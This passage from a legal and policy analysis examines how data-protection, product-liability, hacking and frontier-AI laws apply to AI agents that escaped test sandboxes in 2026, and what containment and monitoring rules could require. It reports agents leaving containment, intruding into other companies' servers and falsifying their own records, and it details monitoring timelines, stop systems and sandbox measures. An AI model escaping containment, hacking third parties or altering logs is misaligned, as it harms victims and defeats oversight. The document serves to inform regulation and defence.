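This exclusion is less useful for pages collected from across the web, because the developer would have to know who published each piece of information. The Act still covers a photograph that a friend posted or a customer list that a hacker leaked. A programmer who carelessly puts her own password in a public code repository has arguably made the password public, but not the records it protects.

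### Why consent and the legitimate uses fit evaluation poorly

Mondaq's *DPDP Act And AI* emphasises that the Act permits processing personal data only with consent or for listed "legitimate uses". A company cannot justify a test by weighing its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses, as it can under the GDPR.

Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data that the stated purpose requires. A company that wants to use 10,000 customer chats in a scam test would have to tell customers about that use and get their agreement. A general statement that it uses data "to improve our services" would probably not be specific enough.

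People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If 200 of those customers later withdrew, the company would normally have to stop using their chats and delete them. It would then test its next model on a slightly different set of chats, making the results harder to compare. The company could avoid both problems by using invented data.

Most of the legitimate uses concern government services, legal obligations, medical emergencies and disasters. Only two of them seem relevant to a developer's own tests:

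- A company may use data that someone has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, if she has not objected. This suits volunteers who write sample emails for an evaluation. It does not suit a customer who asked a chatbot for help with a letter.
- An employer may use employees' data for employment purposes or to protect itself from loss or liability, for instance by preventing corporate espionage. A developer might rely on this to test, with staff emails, whether an agent would leak trade secrets. It would be harder to justify using the same emails to measure how well a new product writes scam messages.

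The Act is easier on developers than the GDPR in one respect. Majmudar & Partners note that it has no separate category of sensitive personal data, so a mention of someone's illness in a set of chats does not trigger an additional prohibition. The company still needs consent or a legitimate use for the chats as a whole.

### Whether an evaluation counts as research

The research exemption is the most promising route for a developer that has no consent. According to the text of section 17(2)(b) on Indian Kanoon, it has three conditions:

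1. The processing is necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes.
2. Nobody will use the data to take a decision about a specific person.
3. The processing meets the standards in the Rules, which include limiting the data to what is necessary and protecting it with reasonable security.

If a test meets these conditions, the rest of the Act does not apply to its processing of personal data. PRS Legislative Research's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023* (2023) describes research as something the government may exempt by notification. In the final Act, the research exemption applies without a notification, unlike the security exemption for government bodies.

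A developer has a good argument that this exemption covers its testing. The Act does not define research, and section 17(2)(b) does not require it to be scientific, independent, published or in the public interest. Most evaluations also produce statistics. If a model writes convincing replies to 62 per cent of the emails in a test set, the company learns about the model and makes no decision about anyone who wrote an email.

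BioSpectrum India's *Can DPDPA’s Research Exemption Power Private Sector Breakthroughs?* (2025) argues for a narrower reading. It finds that Indian policy generally restricts such exemptions for private, profit-driven research unless the research clearly serves the public interest, and predicts the same for this one. The article is about health and pharmaceutical companies and predates the final Rules, but its argument would apply equally to an AI company that tests a product before selling it. A company would also struggle to show that it needed real emails if invented ones would give similar results.

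The ban on decisions about specific people could also matter. In a sealed test, an agent might choose which customer would be easiest to deceive, which is a decision of a kind, though it has no effect on the customer. If the company read the test logs, found a customer who seemed to be planning a fraud and closed his account, it would clearly have used the data to take a decision about him.

The exemption's wording favours developers more than the GDPR's research provisions do. A carefully designed study of a model's capabilities that uses only the real data it needs could reasonably qualify, though a routine check before each product update is less likely to. No court has had to apply the exemption yet, because section 17 comes into force only on 13 May 2027, according to MYND Integrated Solutions' *Section 17*.

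### Security, breach notices and penalties

Section 8 requires a data fiduciary to protect the personal data it controls with reasonable security safeguards. According to Majmudar & Partners, the measures in the Rules include encryption, access controls and keeping logs for at least a year. As under the GDPR, these duties protect real emails in a sandbox but do not require a developer to contain a model to protect other companies.

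The logging rule could still help after an escape, because investigators need records to work out what an agent did. But logs of a test on real data contain personal data too, so keeping them for a year creates another collection that the developer must protect.

Under the Act, a personal data breach includes any unauthorised processing that compromises the confidentiality of personal data, so an intruding agent causes a breach just by reading a customer's record. The organisation responsible for the record must tell the Data Protection Board and every affected person, even if the breach is unlikely to cause harm. It then normally has 72 hours to give the Board a detailed account.

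However, none of the victims in CERT-In's advisory had noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them. The outsourcing exemption also removes the duty to give notice of a breach. If the data at the Noida company concerned only the American company's customers abroad, and the Noida company still held it under their contract, it might not have to notify the Board even after May 2027.

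The Act's highest penalty, for inadequate security, is 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion rupees, or about US$30 million by Mondaq's estimate). Failing to give notice of a data breach can cost up to 200 crore, and breaking the extra duties of a significant data fiduciary up to 150 crore. The limit for most other violations is 50 crore. These limits do not rise with a company's turnover, so they deter the largest AI companies less than they deter a small Indian developer.

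### The check on algorithmic software

The government can designate data fiduciaries as significant based on factors such as how much personal data they process, how sensitive it is, and the risk to people's rights, elections or national security. Mondaq expects that companies operating AI systems could be among them. Significant data fiduciaries will have to appoint a data protection officer and an independent auditor, and carry out an impact assessment every year.

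The most relevant duty for AI developers is in Rule 13, which requires a significant data fiduciary to check that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to put people's rights at risk. The rule covers software it has adopted to host, display, modify, publish, transmit, store, update or share personal data.

It is doubtful whether this includes a model that the company is still testing. A model tested on invented data handles none of the personal data the rule covers. If the test uses real emails, the developer has arguably adopted the model to modify or store them, and would have to check the risk before running it. But "adopted" more naturally describes software that a company has chosen for regular use. The rule therefore fits testing less well than internal deployment, such as when staff use an unreleased model to summarise customer complaints.

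Even where the check applies, it concerns the people whose data the company processes, and it does not clearly require the company to consider whether the model could break into someone else's servers. The audit and impact assessment might draw attention to that risk, but they also start from the company's own use of personal data.

The check may also reach developers through their customers. According to Mondaq, banks and other companies likely to be classed as significant data fiduciaries will have to make sure the AI products they buy don't put people's rights at risk. These customers may ask for test results before signing a contract, which would give developers another reason to run evaluations.

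The government may also require significant data fiduciaries to keep certain personal data in India. A developer under that requirement could not send conversations containing that data to a test cluster in the United States. It would have to run the test in India, remove the personal data or use invented conversations.

### How the Act differs from the GDPR

| Subject | GDPR | DPDP Act |
|---|---|---|
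| Main duties | In force since May 2018 | Due in May 2027 |
| Link to a foreign developer | An EU establishment, an offer of goods or services there, or monitoring of people there | Processing in India, or an offer of goods or services there |
| Testing without consent | Often possible under legitimate interest | Possible only for a listed use or under an exemption |
| Data that people publish themselves | Covered | Excluded |
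| Research | Stays under the law, with some concessions | Exempt from the Act if it meets the conditions |
| Breach notices | Not required if a risk to people is unlikely | Required for every breach, unless an exemption applies |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 250 crore rupees |

A developer that has prepared its tests for the GDPR will therefore need to take further steps in India. In particular, for some tests that it could justify in Europe by its legitimate interests, it will need either to obtain consent or to rely on the research exemption.

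### The plans for an AI law

India's AI policy has changed quickly. In November 2025, the government published AI Governance Guidelines with seven principles and recommendations in six areas, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* reports that the Guidelines recommended focused amendments to existing laws rather than a separate AI law. A month later, the IT ministry's most senior official said that no separate law was planned.

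On 8 October 2026, a week before CERT-In published its advisory, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced a consultation paper on a new AI law. According to Hindustan Times, he told a summit in Delhi that the risks had "crossed a threshold" and that there must be some way to stop AI systems that go out of control. He did not say who would stop them or whether this would apply to models still in testing.

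Officials have since described the plan in different ways. In NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, published on 24 November, they say the government prefers to use existing laws where it can and add provisions on liability and testing standards. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reports that a draft AI law is in its final stages and may set separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* quotes an official who wants stricter rules for critical sectors such as banking. All three reports rely on unnamed sources. The consultation paper was still going through internal checks in late November.

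Requiring models to pass tests before launch would not by itself prevent escapes. Developers would probably run more evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and each one would need containment. CERT-In's advisory already describes suitable measures, so the government could make some of them binding in the new law or through a CERT-In direction.

### The four test situations

The DPDP Act will have little effect on a sealed test of an unreleased model with made-up data. The Act does not specify whether a model's parameters can contain personal data from its training. If the Data Protection Board decided that they can, a developer might need a lawful ground even to run the model. However, the Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and many of the people in the training data would have done so.

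A sealed test on real people's data will be the most tightly regulated of the four. From May 2027, a developer within the Act's territorial scope will need consent, a legitimate use or the research exemption, and will have to protect the data whichever it relies on. Until then, a test in India on customers' bank details or health records comes under the SPDI Rules, which also restrict how companies collect and use such data.

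When an unreleased model escapes and enters an Indian company's systems, the company must already report the intrusion to CERT-In within six hours of learning of it. From May 2027, it will usually also have to tell the Data Protection Board and the affected people. Whether the developer is a data fiduciary for the data its model took depends on much the same arguments as under the GDPR. The research exemption is unlikely to help the developer, because an evaluation does not need the records of a company that was never part of it. If the model has no Indian users, the case against a foreign developer would depend mainly on showing that the model processed the data in India.

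If a released model escapes during a test with relaxed safeguards, the developer may also come under the Act because the developer offers the model to people in India. The link between the test and the Indian service is strongest when the test is meant to improve that service. Relaxing the safeguards does not itself break the Act, but the Data Protection Board could consider this if real users' data leaked from the test.

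## Other laws that reach in-house use and testing

Neither the AI Act nor the two data-protection laws clearly require a developer to contain a test that uses made-up data, but other laws may fill the gap. Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers, and the general law on hacking, negligence and defective products also applies to them.

### What California requires of developers

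California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model. SB 53 can therefore cover a large prototype that the AI Act may leave out.

Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The framework must explain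 how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires the framework to cover certain topics, but the company decides what to say about them. If a company promises to run hacking tests only on an isolated network and breaks that promise, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A violation is much harder to prove if the company promises only "appropriate precautions".

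The law does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test counts. A developer that runs agents through a benchmark is using its model in-house in the ordinary sense, and the state's incident form has an entry for internal use but none for testing. However, the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, and testing fits better under development. The framework should cover risks from testing either way, because it must address catastrophic risk from both, but the rules that mention only internal use may not apply to a test.

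One of those rules requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments, without setting a minimum standard for them, gives companies an incentive to assess less.

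### Why California did not require a report of the July intrusion

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
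2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The July intrusion killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply.

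The exception in California's AI law covers only a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, measures hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably does not apply. They are less sure that the agents deceived OpenAI, and they think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, since almost any gain in capability raises that risk a little.

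They wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified passages in their own records. The falsification strengthens the argument for deception, although someone would still have to show that the agents did it to subvert OpenAI's controls.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. His statement predates the evidence of falsified records. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either.

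Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Audits might have found the weak package store, but nobody can know whether they would have found it in time.

Enforcement of SB 53 is also uncertain. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Fortune reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex; OpenAI disputes the accusation. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, and his office would not say whether it was investigating.

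### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws. The table combines details from the laws' summaries with Kwon and Casper's comparison of California and New York.

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
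|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal use | Framework must cover them | Framework must cover them | Framework must cover them |
| Summaries for the state | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Quarterly | Periodic |
| First report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Register of developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
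| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Coverage of a test | Framework applies; summaries doubtful | Probably as in California | Probably as in California, with an audit |

In all three states, a developer may have to report a critical safety incident that results from a test. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines, but their duty to report is no broader, because all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The July intrusion would raise the same doubts under each law. Kwon and Casper note that the New York law applies only within that state, which could leave out a prototype that a developer builds and tests elsewhere.

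The Illinois audits are the most useful addition for testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they check a large developer's compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors must examine model risks and mitigations, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. If a developer's framework promises isolated test networks, an outside auditor could find out whether they exist before anything escapes. An annual audit could still miss a weakness that appears and causes harm within a few weeks, as happened last summer.

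Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law gives victims no right to sue.

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California's law. Both laws require monthly updates to the person who reported. California's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors from that protection, according to the California State Assembly analysis, although contractors run some of the tests that have escaped the test environment.

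### Hacking offences need a human state of mind

Legislators wrote hacking laws for human intruders. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they use a computer intending to gain access they know is unauthorised. According to a note published by Mondaq, the Act would not apply to an attack by AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot form an intention. That reasoning applies only to the agent, and a prosecutor could still charge the people who ran it.

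Another Mondaq note considers whether section 3 of the Act covers people whose AI agents attack others. The section covers someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer. Because "doing an act" includes causing one, this could cover a person who sends an agent to attack someone. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the person must still know about the unauthorised act, so the note doubts that section 3 covers a developer who was unaware that its agent was attacking anyone.

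American law has a similar requirement. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, and he called it a likely criminal violation. Nobody has shown that OpenAI had that intent. California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, requires the person to act "knowingly", and the legal non-profit that has sued OpenAI under it will probably have to address that requirement.

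The warnings in May and June do not clearly establish the knowledge needed for an offence. Knowing that agents had misused the package store and reached the internet is different from knowing that an agent is inside another company's servers. The case for an offence would be much stronger if staff learned of a break-in while it was happening and let the agents continue.

Under section 43 of India's Information Technology Act, a person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission is liable for damages. The section doesn't mention intent, whereas section 66 makes the same act a crime only if it is dishonest or fraudulent. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that involves a computer in India. The Indian companies whose systems the AI agents entered may therefore have a simpler claim than Hugging Face, though they would still have to persuade a court that the developer is the "person"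 who gained access.

### Negligence and the defence that the AI acted alone

A negligence claim does not require intent, but the victim must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Mondaq points out that OpenAI called the July incident unprecedented but expected such incidents to become more common, which would make it hard to call the next one unforeseeable. The earlier warnings support the argument that the July incident was foreseeable too.

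Switching off classifiers for a test does not by itself prove carelessness, but running that test behind a package store that agents had already broken into is harder to defend.

The type of loss could be a greater obstacle to a negligence claim than foreseeability. Courts in California and England generally reject such claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial. Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and secure its servers, and a court might treat most of the cost of this work as purely financial loss. Patients injured because an agent disabled a hospital's equipment would have a much easier claim.

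Victims might avoid the question of what staff knew by relying on vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. According to Mondaq, no court has decided whether this extends to wrongs that AI agents commit.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defeat a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to testing because it does not require the AI to have been released. OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. AB 316 creates no new claim. The restrictions on recovering financial loss still apply, and a hacking offence still requires proof of knowledge.

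### Product liability and models that never reached the market

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it covers software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so the 1985 directive would govern a European claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

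Under the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product into circulation. The Court of Justice said in *Veedfald* (2001) that this defence covers products that someone else removed from the production process, and products used against the producer's intention before they were finished. The defence would probably cover a prototype that escaped.

But in *Veedfald*, the court held that a Danish health authority had put a product into circulation even though the product never left the authority's control. The authority had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys and used it in its own hospitals, where it ruined a kidney before a transplant. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that uses an unreleased model to provide a service to customers, but a company that only tests the model has a better defence.

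The new directive's criterion is instead whether the manufacturer placed the product on the market or put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product not already on the market. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one does not require use for an intended purpose. A company's test in Dublin could arguably count as the first use, but the same test in California would not.

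Only natural persons can claim under the new directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss or corruption of private data. A hobbyist might have a claim if an agent deleted their private files, but probably not if it only copied their password.

### California's suit and the other investigations

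On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

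The state makes two claims, neither of them under SB 53. One relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its tests. The state can win this claim without proving that anyone intended an attack, but the claim depends partly on what the company promised.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. There is some precedent for using nuisance law against a product's makers. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was hazardous. California will need good evidence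 of what OpenAI knew, and must show that the danger extends well beyond the organisations the company's agents have already reached.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much higher if it also counted individual misleading statements. Even so, an order to secure the tests would probably matter more.

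OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's work since July to understand and address its models' behaviour. IBTimes UK reports that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also describes an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and a request for information from a group of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press, but those cases do not concern testing. The published accounts mention no prosecution or settlement over the 2026 escapes.

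### Prevention, disclosure and compensation

None of these laws sets a specific standard for containing a test. The state frameworks come closest to preventing an escape, because a developer must keep the promises it makes in them, and Illinois will add an outside check from 2028. California's suit could lead to a more specific order, but it would apply only to OpenAI and come after the harm. Fear of later suits may also make developers more careful, especially now that they can no longer call an escape unprecedented.

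The state laws also require disclosure, but mainly to the government and only after grave harm or a particular kind of deception. None of the three laws clearly requires the developer to warn the victim. Victims often have wider disclosure duties than developers. According to Mondaq, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires organisations within its scope to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, whether or not personal data is involved.

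Negligence and product liability law mainly compensates people after they have been harmed, and AB 316 makes such claims somewhat easier in California. These claims suit physical injury and damage to private property better than the losses in the known escapes, which were largely stolen credentials and the cost of repairing business systems. Hacking laws can punish a deliberate attack but probably not an accidental one. Other laws therefore cover some of what the GDPR, the AI Act and the DPDP Act miss after an escape, but they do little to make a developer check its containment before a test begins.

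## What rules on containment and monitoring could require

Most of the law on escaped tests applies after the damage has occurred. Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that the more important question is which powers could prevent such incidents. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own containment and monitoring rules, and the AI Office and India's CERT-In have asked about containment or advised on it. Together, these measures cover nearly everything a binding rule would need, but the companies can change their own rules at any time.

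### Which tests a rule would cover

A rule could apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, to models with dangerous capabilities, or to tests with relaxed safeguards. Compute is the easiest to check, because a company can estimate it before training starts, and the AI Act and California's law already use it. But training compute is the same whether a model is summarising invented letters or attacking a server, so a rule based on compute alone would put heavy duties on harmless tests.

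METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare evaluation results with them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the AI Act, is narrower. The risk processes it describes cover models deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

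A company may not know what a model can do until it has tested it, so it is hard to make a rule about testing depend on the model's capability. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in August by using an existing model as the reference point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring applies to all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for the results the developer wants. A law could similarly presume that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's last one until tests show otherwise.

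OpenAI has since proposed that all developers use the same capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

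Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's rules for outside testers apply to organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, but not to customers who use models with the safeguards on. Relaxed safeguards are a simple trigger, since a developer knows which protections it has switched off. But that trigger alone would miss incidents in ordinary training, such as when an OpenAI model reached the live internet in September. A combined trigger seems best, so that the rule covers any sufficiently capable model that can use tools and places tests with relaxed safeguards in a stricter class.

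### Containment and internet access

OpenAI already varies its controls with the risk. The strictest apply to its Astra models and to other work involving hacking, according to Help Net Security. A legal standard could also set the result that containment must achieve at each level of risk and leave the engineering to the developer. At the highest level, for example, no single failure should let a model reach someone else's computer. Anthropic acknowledges that in the incidents it reported in July, it relied largely on one layer of defence where it needed several.

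Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict internet access by default. Under Anthropic's rules, a hacking test has no connection except to the model itself, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models on 1 October on that condition, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

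Pandit proposes limiting internet access as a remedy after a failure, whereas the companies' restrictions apply from the start. A law could include both.

A complete ban on internet access would go too far, because some evaluations measure how an agent behaves on the real web. In one such test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic now allows exceptions for pre-release models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared scope. CERT-In likewise advises limiting agents to what a task requires.

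So far, the EU has only asked questions about containment. The AI Office began with general questions about test environments, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November. It also asked whether each breach affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The answers could become evidence for a standard, but the questions do not oblige the companies to improve containment.

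### Monitoring and the authority to stop a test

In June, OpenAI's staff let the hacking evaluation continue despite an alert. Under the company's August rules, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's September guidelines add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

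For its own evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI can stop a job centrally through a system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

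In the worst case, these steps take about an hour, with 30 minutes to raise an alert, 30 to assess it and 35 seconds to stop the job. That would have been short enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. An hour may be too long for a faster model, so a law should let the regulator shorten the limit.

The law would also have to specify who can stop a test. CERT-In recommends giving this power to an independent human operator. The operator should not need permission from the team running the test, and restarting should require more approval than stopping, because the team will usually want to finish its work.

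OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used for the model runs it covers. Monitoring an evaluation that used $1 million of computing would therefore cost about $200,000. A frontier developer can probably afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a small research group, which is another reason to confine the strictest duties to the most capable models.

### Records that agents cannot alter

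Agents falsified parts of some records in July. OpenAI's guidelines now recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, for instance in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines mainly cover reinforcement learning, but this recommendation also applies to agents in evaluations and internal deployment.

A legal duty to keep records would need to set a minimum retention period and list the events to record. The list should include people's decisions as well as agents' actions. A regulator investigating the July test would want to know who received the June alert, what they understood and why they let the test continue.

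### A check before the test starts

Other dangerous industries use "safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before the 2026 incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them for AI, for development as well as deployment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further than most company statements by arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

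According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines set out this procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives a separate view of the risk. The team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
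4. If a new problem undermines the case later, such as a newly found security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that used a model as an agent, including evaluations. This requirement is close to the check that could have prevented the July intrusion. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the safety case, but they do not approve it.

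Developers could bring in outsiders as embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, describes them as qualified independent evaluators who get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

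These pledges do not amount to an independent check before each test. An embedded evaluator may see that a sandbox is weak but have no power to stop the test. The AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. A law could give evaluators a specific role, for example by requiring an evaluator's signature before a developer relaxes safeguards in the riskiest tests.

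### Contractors

The escapes that Anthropic disclosed in July took place in a contractor's test environment. The company says its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept these duties:

- Before the evaluation, try to break out of the sandbox using the model itself, offline and under close supervision.
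- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other methods when a task is impossible.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. Phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment that may be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network use, and end the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

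Only Anthropic can enforce these commitments. A law could instead require the developer to check the contractor's environment before handing over a model with reduced safeguards, and require the contractor to run the test safely. Neither could then avoid responsibility by blaming the other if the model escaped.

The duty to monitor could conflict with the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers need permission to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs. Anthropic avoids the conflict by having the evaluator run the monitor, so that the developer needs to hear only about violations.

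### Notices and penalties

OpenAI's guidelines would reportedly have the company tell affected third parties as soon as possible, which CERT-In also recommends, and publish the findings of serious investigations. A binding deadline should start when the developer detects unauthorised access outside the test environment. If it started only when the developer understood the damage, a slow investigation would delay the warning to the victim.

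Regulators should also hear about near misses, because the same weakness may cause harm in the next test. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November joint statement by the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, recommends learning from near misses, along with incident reporting and independent evaluation. It does not propose a specific duty for internal tests.

The companies' rules carry no legal penalties. OpenAI makes senior leaders answerable for the safety case and for the response to incidents, and includes this in performance reviews. That may influence managers, but outsiders cannot enforce it.

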